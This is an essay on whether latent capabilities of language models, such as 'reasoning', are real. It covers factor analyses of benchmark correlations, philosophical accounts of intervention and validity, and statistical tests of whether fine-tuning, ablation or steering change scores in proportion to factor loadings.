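# Testing whether AI capabilities are real by changing the model: training transfer, ablation and steering

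## What a latent capability is, and why correlated scores leave its reality open

A large language model is a computer program trained to predict the next word of a text. Training adjusts its parameters, which number in the billions in current systems, until its predictions match a vast body of writing. Because that writing includes arguments, exam answers and computer code, a model that predicts it well can also write them on request. Developers measure how well it does so with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, one of the best known, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems.

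Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. People usually explain this by an ability inside the models, such as "reasoning", that helps with many tests. A latent capability is an ability of this kind, which nobody observes directly but which people suppose causes performance on several tasks. Its indicator tasks are the tasks whose scores people take as signs of it.

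Psychologists have known of the same pattern in people for more than a century. People with better verbal skills also tend to have better memories and faster processing, and these consistently positive correlations are called the positive manifold (Ilić and Gignac, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, 2023). Krakauer stresses in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that "general intelligence" in this tradition refers to the correlations between abilities, so having many abilities is not enough to qualify. Ilić and Gignac prefer the term "artificial general ability" for language models, because it is still disputed whether the models have intelligence or only something like learned achievement.

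Researchers can change a language model far more freely than they can change a person. They can fine-tune it, which means training an already trained model further on chosen data, either by having it imitate examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They can also change the model's internal workings directly. Ablation switches off a part of the model, often by setting its output to zero, to show which tasks the model then does worse. The part might be an attention head, one of the many small components that move information between positions in a text, for example from a name to a later pronoun. Steering leaves the parts alone and, while the model runs, adds to or subtracts from its internal activity along a chosen direction. All three are interventions, meaning deliberate changes to one thing made to see what else changes.

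### The one-factor model

The simplest exact statement of a latent capability is one equation:

X_i = λ_i η + ε_i

Here X_i is a language model's score on task i, rescaled so that the scores of all the models under study have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The Greek letter η (eta) is the model's level of the latent capability, on the same kind of scale, and has the same value for every task. The loading λ_i (lambda) measures how strongly the score on task i depends on η. The term ε_i (epsilon) covers everything else that affects the score, including knowledge that only this task requires, quirks of the answer format, and luck.

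The equation comes with the assumption that the ε of each task is uncorrelated with η and with the ε of every other task. Because of this assumption, if we multiply the equations for tasks i and j and average over all the language models, every term containing ε disappears, leaving λ_i λ_j. The correlation between two tasks is therefore the product of their loadings. The square of a loading is the share of the variance in that task's scores that comes from η.

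Suppose arithmetic has a loading of 0.8, logic puzzles 0.6 and code repair 0.5. Arithmetic and logic should then correlate at 0.48, arithmetic and code repair at 0.40, and logic and code repair at 0.30.

Factor analysis runs this calculation backwards, from observed correlations to loadings. With three tasks there are three correlations and three unknown loadings, so a solution nearly always exists and finding one proves little. With four tasks there are six correlations and four loadings, and the equation can fail because it requires r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ to be equal (r₁₂ is the correlation between tasks 1 and 2, and so on). The factor η describes differences between language models. An ability that every model had to the same degree would not affect the correlations, and a factor inferred from them need not correspond to a component inside any single model.

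### What factor analyses of language models found

The clearest one-factor result comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), which analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. A standard check that compares the data with random data indicated a single factor. That factor accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it, so any two benchmarks should correlate at about 0.58 or more.

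The result holds for the benchmarks that leaderboards happen to include. Haznitrama and colleagues also adapted three tests from neuropsychology and gave them to ten models. The average over the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the average over eleven standard benchmarks. However, the picture version of one test, Raven's matrices (a pattern-completion puzzle), correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to settle anything, but a different choice of tasks might well have produced a less clear factor.

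High loadings also do not guarantee that one factor fits. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, Federiakin (2025) fitted the one-factor model to 3,792 models on six benchmarks from the older leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. The loadings ran from 0.65 to nearly 1, but a common index of misfit was 0.304, far above the acceptable limit of 0.08. MMLU and GSM8K correlated more than the shared factor could explain, probably because MMLU contains many science and mathematics questions. On the newer leaderboard, with 1,543 models and six different benchmarks, the misfit was 0.134, and 0.092 after a correction for guessing. Federiakin still concludes that there is a general factor, along with further dependencies between particular benchmarks.

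Other studies needed more factors from the start. Kearns (2025) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that Ilić and Gignac could not get an acceptable fit when they sorted leaderboard tasks into the categories of human intelligence research. They settled on two factors for 591 models, a general one with an average loading of 0.81 and one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These factors explained 82% of the variance, though with so few models the fit was poor (0.26 on the same index of misfit). Some tasks also loaded on unexpected factors. For example, a test of social bias loaded on "reasoning" as heavily as the mathematics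 problems did.

In Burnell and colleagues' data, instruction-tuned models, which are fine-tuned to follow requests, tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language-modelling factor (−0.50). A single ability would not easily explain both differences. But the data compare different models, not the same model before and after tuning, and the instruction-tuned models differed from the rest in other ways too.

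Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors across 60 models and 44 tasks. They acknowledge that this number is partly a choice, since they picked it using a rule of thumb and a target for the variance explained, and they use "skill" only as a descriptive label. They also note that whenever there are two or more factors, they can be rotated, meaning replaced with mixtures of one another, and the new set reproduces the correlations exactly as well as the old. We therefore can't tell from the data which set is real.

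The scale of the scores can affect how many large factors an analysis finds. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of a reasoning benchmark and retained five factors, one of which accounted for 72% of the shared variance. After a transformation that stretches the scale near the floor and the ceiling, the same data gave three sizeable factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns argues that the dominant factor was an illusion created by ignoring model size. However, that factor split after the change of scale alone, before model size was included in the analysis, so the split is weak support for the argument.

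These results suggest that a large common factor is a robust feature of benchmark data, but that the number and identity of the smaller factors are not. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is consistent with this. It reports one large component and a second of borderline significance, which seems to mark models that are good at acting over many steps but weaker at vision and mathematics.

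### Three explanations of the same correlations

Suppose a researcher has only the scores of several hundred models on the three earlier tasks, and those scores have correlations of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. At least three quite different situations would have produced them.

The equation seems to describe models that each have some level of a single ability, which helps a lot with arithmetic, somewhat less with logic and least with code repair.

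Now suppose there is no shared ability, and every model has three separate skills, each learned from its own kind of material: worked sums, puzzle collections and software archives. Richer developers gather more of all three. Let b be the developer's budget, on the usual scale, and let the three scores be 0.8b, 0.6b and 0.5b, each plus its own independent remainder. The correlations are exactly the same as before, because b has taken the place of η. But b is a fact about how the model was made, and nothing inside the model corresponds to it.

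The three skills can also be separate, with no single quantity behind all of them. Suppose developers buy three ready-made training packages, which mix arithmetic with logic, arithmetic with code repair, and logic with code repair. How much a model gets of one package is unrelated to how much it gets of the others. The arithmetic-and-logic package accounts for 48% of the variance in both the arithmetic and the logic scores, the arithmetic-and-code package for 40% in its two tasks, and the logic-and-code package for 30% in its two. The correlations are again 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, and a factor analysis will again give one factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5.

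In this last construction, with three tasks and packages of two, the average correlation cannot exceed 0.5, but Burnell and colleagues found an average of 0.56 and Ilić and Gignac one of 0.73. The packages would have to be broader to match real data, which is plausible because many developers follow the initial training with a stage that mixes mathematics, code and general instructions.

Resources clearly explain part of the observed correlation. When Kearns subtracted the score expected on each subtask from a model's parameter count, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Parameter count is only a rough stand-in for data, though larger models usually train on more text. Only Burnell and colleagues examined the amount of text directly. They found almost no correlation between it and any of their factors, but this result is uninformative because they knew the amount for only 19 models,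 and it varied little more than twofold among them. Time has a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that cover a long period show higher correlations. Krakauer, whose data cover 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, treats time as a separate dimension of the analysis.

None of this rules out a shared ability. Size, data and later release dates may raise scores on every task because they raise one ability that every task depends on. Kearns's own preferred equation has a similar form, in which size affects several capabilities and these affect scores. The correlations cannot show what connects these factors to the scores.

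### The proposal to test by intervention

Realists and instrumentalists interpret this gap differently. Realists hold that a latent capability exists in the model, whether or not anyone measures it, and causes the scores. Instrumentalists hold that a capability is a useful device for summarising and predicting scores and need not correspond to anything in the model. An instrumentalist can accept every factor analysis above, and Maimon and colleagues come close to this position when they caution about the word "skill".

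The proposal examined here offers a way to decide between them by treating a latent capability as real if interventions on it change performance across its indicator tasks as predicted. It draws on an account of validity in which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute causes the scores. Kearns calls the thesis's model purely observational and names interventions on an AI model's internal circuits as a way past that limitation.

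In the example, a researcher could take one finished model and fine-tune it on logic puzzles alone until its logic score rises. If a single ability underlies all three tasks and the training raised it, arithmetic and code repair should also improve, in proportion to their loadings (the proportional-change test). If the skills are separate and correlated only because richer developers had more of every kind of data, arithmetic and code repair should not change. They should not change either if the skills had merely come in the same packages. But more of the arithmetic-and-logic package would raise both of those scores, which could look like a shared ability to someone who didn't know what the package contained.

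A realist whose prediction fails can reply that the fine-tuning may have taught only a trick specific to logic puzzles, changing ε for that task but not the shared ability η. This reply is sometimes right, but it can't always be right, or no result would ever count against a capability. So the test needs evidence of what the intervention changed, and that evidence must be separate from the scores it is meant to explain.

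## Why changing something is taken as evidence that it is real

The best-known argument that something is real because we can use it to change other things is about electrons, which nobody can see. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking describes an experiment that convinced him electrons are real, not just a convenient fiction that organises what physicists observe. Physicists were looking for electric charges smaller than the electron's by measuring the charge on a very cold ball of niobium. To change its charge, they sprayed the ball with electrons or with positrons, the electron's positively charged counterpart. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

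Hacking's argument depends on what the physicists used the electrons for. In the niobium experiment, the electrons were a tool for investigating something else, and the physicists relied on them as they relied on their magnets and pumps. Hacking thinks that we have to believe in what we use this way. Experimenting on a supposed entity does not require the same belief, since the experiment may show that it doesn't exist. The belief covers the entity and the few properties that make it useful, and members of one team can still hold incompatible theories of the electron. Likewise, someone could believe that language models have a shared reasoning ability while rejecting every current theory of how it works.

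People can produce an effect reliably and still be wrong about its cause. Eighteenth-century chemists regularly obtained metal by heating ores with charcoal, which removes oxygen from the ore. Many believed that the charcoal was instead adding phlogiston, a supposed substance of fire that does not exist. Similarly, when a developer trains a model on logic puzzles and it gets better at programming, something in the training produced the improvement, but "reasoning" is a guess at what it was.

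The psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. By this definition, a benchmark measures reasoning only if models have that ability and differences in it cause the differences in their scores. High correlations with other benchmarks are not enough, because differences in developers' budgets could produce them without any shared ability.

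Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, defends the weaker condition that a test validly measures an attribute only if the attribute has some causal influence on the result. He thinks even critics will find this hard to deny. Anyone who rejects it must accept that a test could be valid even if its result would stay the same however much the attribute changed. If the test result and the attribute merely share a cause, the result stops tracking the attribute when the attribute changes for some other reason.

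### What a clean intervention requires

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward defines X as a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while everything off the path from X to Y stays fixed. People don't have to be able to carry out the intervention, so the moon's gravity can count as a cause of the tides. The definition does not explain causation in non-causal terms, since an intervention itself causes X to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* defends the approach, arguing that it can still clarify what causal claims mean.

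Woodward sets four conditions that a change must meet to count as an intervention. To illustrate them, let I be fine-tuning on logic puzzles, X the model's level of reasoning, and Y its score on code repair.

To show that a capability is real by changing it, an experimenter must change the capability itself. Fine-tuning will probably raise a model's score on logic puzzles, but a higher score doesn't show that the capability has changed, since the model may have learned only a trick specific to the puzzles.

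The intervention must also take control of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes. A strong thermostat does this to a room's temperature, because the weather outside stops affecting it. Fine-tuning does not, since it starts from whatever abilities the model already has, and training on the same puzzles might help a large model more than a small one. Philosophers call such an intervention soft. Statisticians often learn about causes from soft interventions, for example by sending some patients a letter that encourages them to get vaccinated. The softness matters even less for language models, because a researcher can copy a model, fine-tune one copy and leave the other alone. The copies have the same size and earlier training, so neither of these can explain a later difference between them.

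Any effect of the intervention (I) on the outcome (Y) must go through the thing being changed (X). The Stanford Encyclopedia's counterexample is a drug that has no effect of its own, given to patients who recover because receiving a treatment encourages them. Fine-tuning has many possible side routes like this. It might teach the model to write longer solutions, or to put its answer where the scoring program looks for it, and either could raise the code-repair score without improving the model's reasoning. Medical researchers handle placebo effects by giving some patients a pill without the drug. The equivalent here is to fine-tune another copy of the model on texts that have the same layout and length but need no logic, and to count only the gain beyond that copy's. Control groups can't settle every case, because whether a habit of checking one's answer is a side route or part of reasoning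 depends on what "reasoning" means.

The intervention I must be unrelated to any other cause of Y that bypasses X. A barometer's needle does not cause storms, but if an experimenter looks up the air pressure and moves the needle by hand to match it, the needle will still predict them. Comparing a company's new "reasoning" model with its predecessor has a similar problem if the company also trained the new model on fresher data and more code. Training copies of one model according to a fixed plan removes most of this problem. It comes back if the researchers run the training several times and report the run with the best code-repair score, because the choice of run then depends on Y.

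For language models, the hard part is showing that the fine-tuning changed reasoning and that it affected code repair only through that change.

### Interventions that change several things at once

Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, argues that psychologists can rarely show this. He calls interventions that change several variables at once "fat-handed", as a hand too big for a piano presses several keys. A therapist who persuades an anxious patient to think fewer negative thoughts may also improve the patient's sleep, and then nobody knows which change reduced the anxiety. Eronen says it is unknown how far such interventions support conclusions about causes. Psychological measurement also makes it hard to estimate reliably what an intervention changed. Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, is more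 hopeful. He holds that psychology does explain behaviour by specifying how it would have differed if an intervention had changed a psychological state, and he takes examples from research on perception.

Fine-tuning is fat-handed if it changes other causes of the code-repair score along with reasoning. It usually adjusts a very large number of parameters, but that alone doesn't make it fat-handed, since one ability could be spread over millions of them. The parameters aren't labeled by the ability they support, so we can't tell just from which ones changed how many distinct causes of the score changed.

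"Reasoning" might also name several things. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses a standard example of this problem, total cholesterol. It includes both HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which promotes it. Two patients can have the same total and very different risks, so "raise total cholesterol" does not describe a definite experiment. Eronen's 2024 paper gives an example from psychology, "impaired concentration", which can mean that a patient's mind goes blank, that intrusive thoughts interrupt it, or that it drifts off topic. If "reasoning" similarly covers both following a chain of deductions and searching among possible solutions, training could improve either ability, and the two might affect code repair differently.

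The test is also circular. We want to know whether changing a model's capability changes its scores on the indicator tasks, but those scores are our main evidence that the capability changed. *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model* (van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla, 2017) illustrates the problem with alcohol. A person who drinks heavily will do worse on an intelligence test. The drinking might have lowered the person's intelligence, or it might have lowered the scores directly by making the person clumsy or careless. Because we observe intelligence only through the scores, we can't tell which happened.

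Physicists once faced a similar circle, which Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Checking that the fluid in a thermometer expands evenly as it gets hotter requires knowing the temperature, which requires a thermometer. In the nineteenth century Victor Regnault made progress by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed well. Regnault never escaped the circle, but he found a test that mercury thermometers failed.

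Researchers can do the same with language models. They can estimate how much the capability changed from some of the indicator tasks, then predict the change on the remaining tasks. They can also raise the capability in different ways, such as fine-tuning on logic, fine-tuning on geometry and steering. Each of these is probably fat-handed, but their side effects are likely to differ. If all three move the same tasks by the same relative amounts, a shared ability becomes a better explanation than a coincidence of side effects. This argument depends on the interventions being varied, since three training sets that all reward long written solutions would have the same side effect. Evidence from inside the model could help too, but researchers usually need the tasks themselves to find the relevant parts, so some circularity remains.

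Experiments on models are easier than experiments on people in one respect, because one copy of a model can receive a treatment while an identical copy does not. Eronen notes that psychologists mostly establish causes for groups, and that such findings don't allow conclusions about individuals. In *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics*, Hood (2008) thinks that people who construct and use mental tests treat abilities as real, whatever philosophy they profess. Yet he denies that *g*, the general factor of intelligence, is a cause within a person, because the statistical models of *g* describe only differences between people. Likewise, the η of the one-factor model describes only differences between AI models. A fine-tuning experiment on a single model therefore tests a stronger claim than any factor analysis supports, namely that the factor is a cause within that model. If the experiment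 doesn't support this claim, the factor may still correctly describe how models differ.

### Whether a hidden cause is needed at all

Some philosophers would still speak of capabilities but not treat them as hidden causes of behaviour. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, accepts that Borsboom's account may be defensible for people, whose abilities are plausibly connected to biological and cognitive mechanisms. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning, as opposed to producing behaviour that resembles human reasoning. He thinks realists must provide particularly strong evidence to infer an inner attribute from behaviour.

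Freiesleben considers three possible responses. The first is to point to research on the inner workings of models, but he thinks this has mainly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, and addition. The second is to conclude that benchmarks measure no capability and stop ascribing capabilities to models. He calls this overly restrictive, because such ascriptions help people describe and predict what models do. The third is to identify the capability with the behaviour itself. But a model's behaviour on one kind of task does not generally cause its behaviour on another, so this response gives up the claim that the capability causes the scores.

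His alternative comes from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who proposed in 1955 that a construct, meaning a theoretical attribute such as intelligence, gets its meaning from its place in a web of relations. Freiesleben calls this web a nomological, or lawlike, network. A network for reasoning would link it to narrow tasks such as continuing number sequences and solving syllogisms. It would also include the predictions that reasoning correlates with working memory and is roughly unrelated to emotional intelligence. Researchers should write the network down before they build a benchmark, then check the scores of many models against it. Such checks are easier with models than with people, who are difficult to test on many constructs. When the scores and the network disagree, either could be wrong, and Freiesleben thinks researchers should often doubt the benchmark first.

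Correlations between scores cannot show whether a shared ability or the developer's budget produced them. Freiesleben accepts that coherence alone does not meet Borsboom's standard. He replies that if there are causes, the predicted correlations are among their consequences, and that if there are none, coherent scores still partly justify the psychological vocabulary. However, Cronbach and Meehl's networks can contain laws as well as correlations, and one such law could be that training on logic also improves code repair. Someone who follows Freiesleben can therefore run every intervention that a realist proposes and disagree only about the conclusion. Freiesleben rejects realism mostly because the evidence for it is missing, so robust links between a model's internal structure and its behaviour on complex tasks would weaken his case considerably.

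Empiricists would resist the realist conclusion even then. They follow Bas van Fraassen, who argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that accepting a theory means believing only that it is empirically adequate, or fits everything observable. Realists have objected that this view cannot make sense of measurement. Peterson reports in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences* that Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden made this objection in *The theoretical status of latent variables* (2003), arguing that an estimate of someone's ability can be mistaken only if there is something for it to be mistaken about. Hood later replied that a researcher can test a hypothesis about a hidden attribute without believing the attribute exists, but must at least think that data could in principle justify that belief.

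Peterson rejects this weaker requirement as well. His example is a survey in which 1,200 people answered twelve questions about their needs at work. One model uses all twelve questions to measure three needs, and another uses only six of them. Their misfit scores, 0.058 and 0.019, are both below the 0.08 limit. Peterson treats the models as incompatible. He argues that if good fit justified believing that a model is true, researchers could justifiably believe a contradiction, but they can believe without contradiction that both models fit. The example is weak because the models differ mainly in which questions they keep, so they may not conflict at all. Evidence that favours two rivals equally would also normally justify belief in neither. But models that do conflict can fit the same data equally well, as the budget example showed.

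An empiricist can extend the argument to interventions. If the equation with η correctly predicts a model's scores after fine-tuning, it is a good instrument, and believing that η corresponds to something inside the model adds no prediction. Predictors are often useful without being causes. Eronen points out that intelligence tests predict academic achievement although "intelligence" may not name any single cause, and that barometers predict storms without causing them.

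The barometer example also shows where this argument is weakest. A barometer's readings predict storms only as long as nobody moves the needle. By contrast, a quantity that still predicts scores after people deliberately change it is a cause by Woodward's definition. An empiricist who agrees about what would happen under every possible intervention has accepted the causal claim and objects only to the word "real". Van Fraassen's followers can avoid this by limiting their belief to observations that people actually make, including future ones. They can then expect the next experiment to turn out as predicted but cannot say what would have happened in experiments that nobody ever runs, which makes little difference for most practical purposes.

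Van Bork and colleagues add that the purely descriptive reading cannot explain why tasks share variance. It treats the factor as only that shared variance, and nothing causes itself. A causal reading also commits researchers to a hypothesis that can turn out false. Peterson answers that an explanation is just an empirically adequate answer to a "why" question. Argument alone cannot settle this, since wanting an explanation is not evidence that a particular one is true. Van Bork and colleagues recommend the causal reading only where there is reason to expect a common cause.

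### What a successful test would establish

Suppose the experiments go as well as a realist could hope: researchers fine-tune copies of one model on different indicator tasks, the untrained tasks improve in proportion to their loadings, and the control training does nothing. The developer's budget cannot explain this, because it did not change. But the psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues have proposed that human abilities correlate because many separate ones help each other to grow, and the same could be true of a model. Better arithmetic might directly improve code repair without any shared ability behind the two. Van Bork and colleagues explain how interventions can distinguish such theories. If a common cause produces the correlations, a change confined to one indicator leaves the others alone, whereas if the indicators influence each other, the change spreads. Gains on untrained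 tasks fit both theories, because training could also raise the shared ability itself, so the evidence for a shared ability has to come from the pattern of the gains. A single ability should produce the same pattern whichever task researchers train, while direct help should produce patterns that depend on the task.

Even the right pattern would not prove that there is only one cause. Two mechanisms that rise and fall together under every intervention so far would look like one until somebody changed one without the other. The pattern also would not show that the cause should be called "reasoning". A tendency to write out more intermediate steps could raise many scores together, and it would be a real common cause, but not quite what most people mean by reasoning. At most, the test can show that one common cause explains the changes better than the rival explanations that researchers have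 thought of and compared with it. A network like Freiesleben's is useful to realists too when they decide what to call that cause, because it specifies in advance which other abilities reasoning should go with and which it should not.

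## What one shared capability predicts when a model is changed

If one latent capability produces a language model's scores on several tasks, raising that capability should raise all the scores, with gains in a fixed ratio to each other. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, derived this ratio and showed how to check it without observing the capability. They were writing about psychological questionnaires, but the mathematics applies equally to benchmarks.

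Researchers often treat two claims about a shared capability, η, as one. The basic claim is that the one-factor equation, X_i = λ_i η + ε_i, fits the correlations between the scores. The structural claim adds that anything that changes the scores does so by changing η, and that the scores have no effects of their own. The basic claim can be true when the structural one is false. For example, separate skills that correlate only through developers' budgets fit the equation perfectly, but training one of them changes only one score.

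### Deriving the ratio

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes several copies of a language model on the same data. Training is partly random, so the copies differ slightly, and the researcher compares their average scores with the original model's.

The trained copies' average score on task i is λ_i times their average level of η, plus their average ε_i. The original model's score has the same form. Subtracting one from the other gives

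ΔX_i = λ_i Δη + Δε_i

where Δ (delta) means the change that the training produced. If the training reaches the scores only through η, as the structural claim requires, it leaves ε_i alone on average and the last term is zero. Then ΔX_i = λ_i Δη, and for any other task j, ΔX_j = λ_j Δη.

Nobody knows Δη, but it is the same number in both equations. Multiplying the first by λ_j and the second by λ_i makes their right-hand sides identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal too:

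λ_i ΔX_j = λ_j ΔX_i

This equality contains only loadings and score changes, which researchers can estimate, because the unobserved capability η has dropped out. In the proportional-change test, researchers check the equality for every pair of tasks. Equivalently, dividing each task's score change by its loading should give the same number for every task, which is the amount by which η moved.

The equality must hold between any two groups of models if, once we know η, a model's group gives no further information about its scores. This condition is strong, which is why the test can fail. The derivation does not require uncorrelated ε terms across tasks or a randomised experiment.

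### A worked example

Suppose mathematics has a loading of 0.8, writing code 0.6 and logic puzzles 0.5. Fine-tuning raises η by 0.5, which is half a standard deviation across the AI models used to estimate the loadings. The predicted gains are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 standard deviations for mathematics, 0.30 for code and 0.25 for logic.

Suppose the researcher observes gains of 0.40 in mathematics, 0.05 in code and 0 in logic. Dividing each gain by its loading gives an implied rise in η of 0.5 for mathematics, about 0.08 for code and 0 for logic. The equality for mathematics and code requires 0.8 × 0.05 to equal 0.6 × 0.40, but the products are 0.04 and 0.24.

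Changing the size of the shift doesn't fix the mismatch. The best fit by least squares is a rise of 0.28, which predicts gains of 0.22, 0.17 and 0.14. That is too low for mathematics and too high for the other two tasks. Whether the mismatch could be due to chance depends on how precisely the gains were measured. If each gain has a standard error of 0.05, the squared misses, divided by the squared standard error, add up to about 26. Chance alone would produce a total above 6 only one time in twenty. With a standard error of 0.15, the total is about 2.9, and the same gains would not refute the prediction. A study with noisy scores can therefore pass this test only because its measurements are too imprecise to reveal a mismatch.

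The conflict also appears in the ratio of two loadings, which Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, point out can be estimated from either the correlations between scores or the treatment effects. Logic's correlations with code (0.30) and mathematics (0.40) imply that the code loading is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 of the mathematics loading, while the treatment effects imply 0.05/0.40 = 0.125. Fu and Green conclude that when two such estimates differ this much, at least one assumption is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. The tasks may share something besides η, such as question style, which would distort the estimate from correlations but not the one from the treatment.

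The gains of 0.40, 0.05 and 0 refute the claim that this training changed the scores only by raising a capability with these loadings. If the training data were mathematics problems, a realist can still reply that the model learned only a trick for solving them, but then the gain in mathematics is no longer evidence of a higher shared capability.

A fairer test leaves out the trained task and checks whether the untrained ones gained in proportion. This gives less information, since with three tasks, training on one leaves two others and so only one check. The realist must also specify beforehand some training that should raise the capability.

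### Two statistical tests and the table of changes

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt built two tests that allow for sampling error. Both find the set of averages that fits the predicted pattern exactly and is closest to the observed averages, then measure the remaining gap relative to the noise in the data. If the structural claim is true, this measure should average about the number of independent checks. A much larger value is evidence against the claim.

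The first test uses loadings estimated from the correlations, so it needs at least three tasks. With d tasks and p groups (counting the untreated group), it makes (d − 1)(p − 1) independent checks. The estimated loadings are right only if the ε terms are uncorrelated. Two benchmarks that draw their questions from the same competition may break that assumption, and the test could then reject the structural claim because the loadings are wrong.

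The second test needs no loadings. If every change goes through η, the change in task i under intervention z must be a product α_i β_z, where α_i depends only on the task and β_z only on the intervention. The test estimates the unknown α_i from the changes themselves. It works with only two tasks but needs at least three groups, for example an untreated group and two groups given different kinds of training, because one kind of training gives a single row of changes, which always fits some set of α_i.

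A table with a row for each intervention and a column for each task makes the pattern visible. With the loadings from the example, it might look like this:

| Intervention | Shift in η | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on geometry | +0.5 | +0.40 | +0.30 | +0.25 |
| Short fine-tuning on deduction | +0.2 | +0.16 | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| Ablation of some attention heads | −1.0 | −0.80 | −0.60 | −0.50 |

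Each row of changes is a multiple, possibly negative, of the same three loadings, so the table has rank one. A single shared capability predicts this for any set of interventions, as long as each one affects the scores only through η.

Rank one is a weaker result than a match with the loadings. Suppose one kind of training produces gains of 0.40, 0.05 and 0, and another produces 0.20, 0.025 and 0. The second row is half the first, so the table has rank one and passes the second test, but neither row is close to proportional to the loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt present the two conditions as equivalent, but their proof gets from the pattern back to the loadings by choosing loadings that fit the pattern. The second test therefore shows whether the interventions all changed one thing, and only the first shows whether that thing has the loadings that the factor analysis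 found.

If researchers leave out each trained task, the smallest table that allows a check without known loadings has four tasks. For example, comparing training on task 1 with training on task 2 requires two other tasks that were untrained in both cases.

### What happened when the tests met real data

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied both tests to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a questionnaire with five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", each rated from 1 to 7. Earlier work had found that a single factor accounts for much of the variation in the answers, and researchers usually add the ratings up. Kim and colleagues had previously analyzed data on 12,998 Americans from the Health and Retirement Study and found that people in the top third of scores were 26% less likely to die within four years than people in the bottom third.

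Kim and colleagues also looked at each statement separately. Four had risk ratios between 0.72 and 0.85. The fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", had a ratio of 0.98, which is practically no relation.

If a single quantity called life satisfaction explains the link between the answers and death, the survivors and the people who died should differ on each statement in proportion to its loading. The first test of this prediction, on 12,135 people, gave a value of 57.25. If the prediction were true, the expected value would be about 4, and chance would produce a value as large as 57.25 about once in 90 billion tries. The second test needs more groups, so VanderWeele and Vansteelandt divided people by whether they had died and whether they had exercised at least weekly before the study began. On 10,362 people, it gave 141.73, where about 8 would be expected.

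Tests on samples of this size can detect tiny departures, and they measure how sure we can be of a departure rather than how large it is. But the risk ratios suggest that the departure matters in practice, at least for the fifth statement. We can't tell from this result which alternative is right. The statements may measure several kinds of satisfaction, or age may influence how people answer one statement without changing how satisfied they are. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt conclude only that no single satisfaction variable connects all five answers to the outcome, not that the scale is bad. Without the fifth statement, the other four might be consistent in how they predict mortality, but they could still differ in how they predict some other outcome.

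A total can also hide which of its components accounts for an association. *Causal inference and constructed measures* (VanderWeele, 2020) discusses a study of 76,362 participants in the Nurses' Health Study that used an index of social integration, which adds up marriage, close friends, community groups and attendance at religious services. The best-integrated quarter had a rate of heart disease 0.79 times that of the least integrated quarter. Taken separately, only frequent religious attendance showed a clear association (a ratio of 0.82), and the ratios for the other components were close to 1. Someone who saw only the total might have recommended making more friends. Similarly, a gain in a benchmark's average may come entirely from one of the subjects it covers.

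### Antidepressants: did the treatment change the trait or the items?

Antidepressant trials are a useful comparison because the researchers actually intervene. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) pooled 24 randomised trials that compared SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant, with a placebo. It analysed 5,313 patients who were rated after six weeks on a 17-item scale covering mood, guilt, sleep, appetite and other symptoms.

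On average, the drugs reduced symptoms by 0.20 on the log-odds scale, where 0 means no effect. But the effect varied across items with a standard deviation of 0.18, nearly as large as the average. When Gilbert and colleagues allowed for this variation, the standard error of the average effect almost doubled, which is equivalent to losing three quarters of the patients. For a new item similar to those on the scale, they predicted anything from a reduction of 0.58 to an increase of 0.17.

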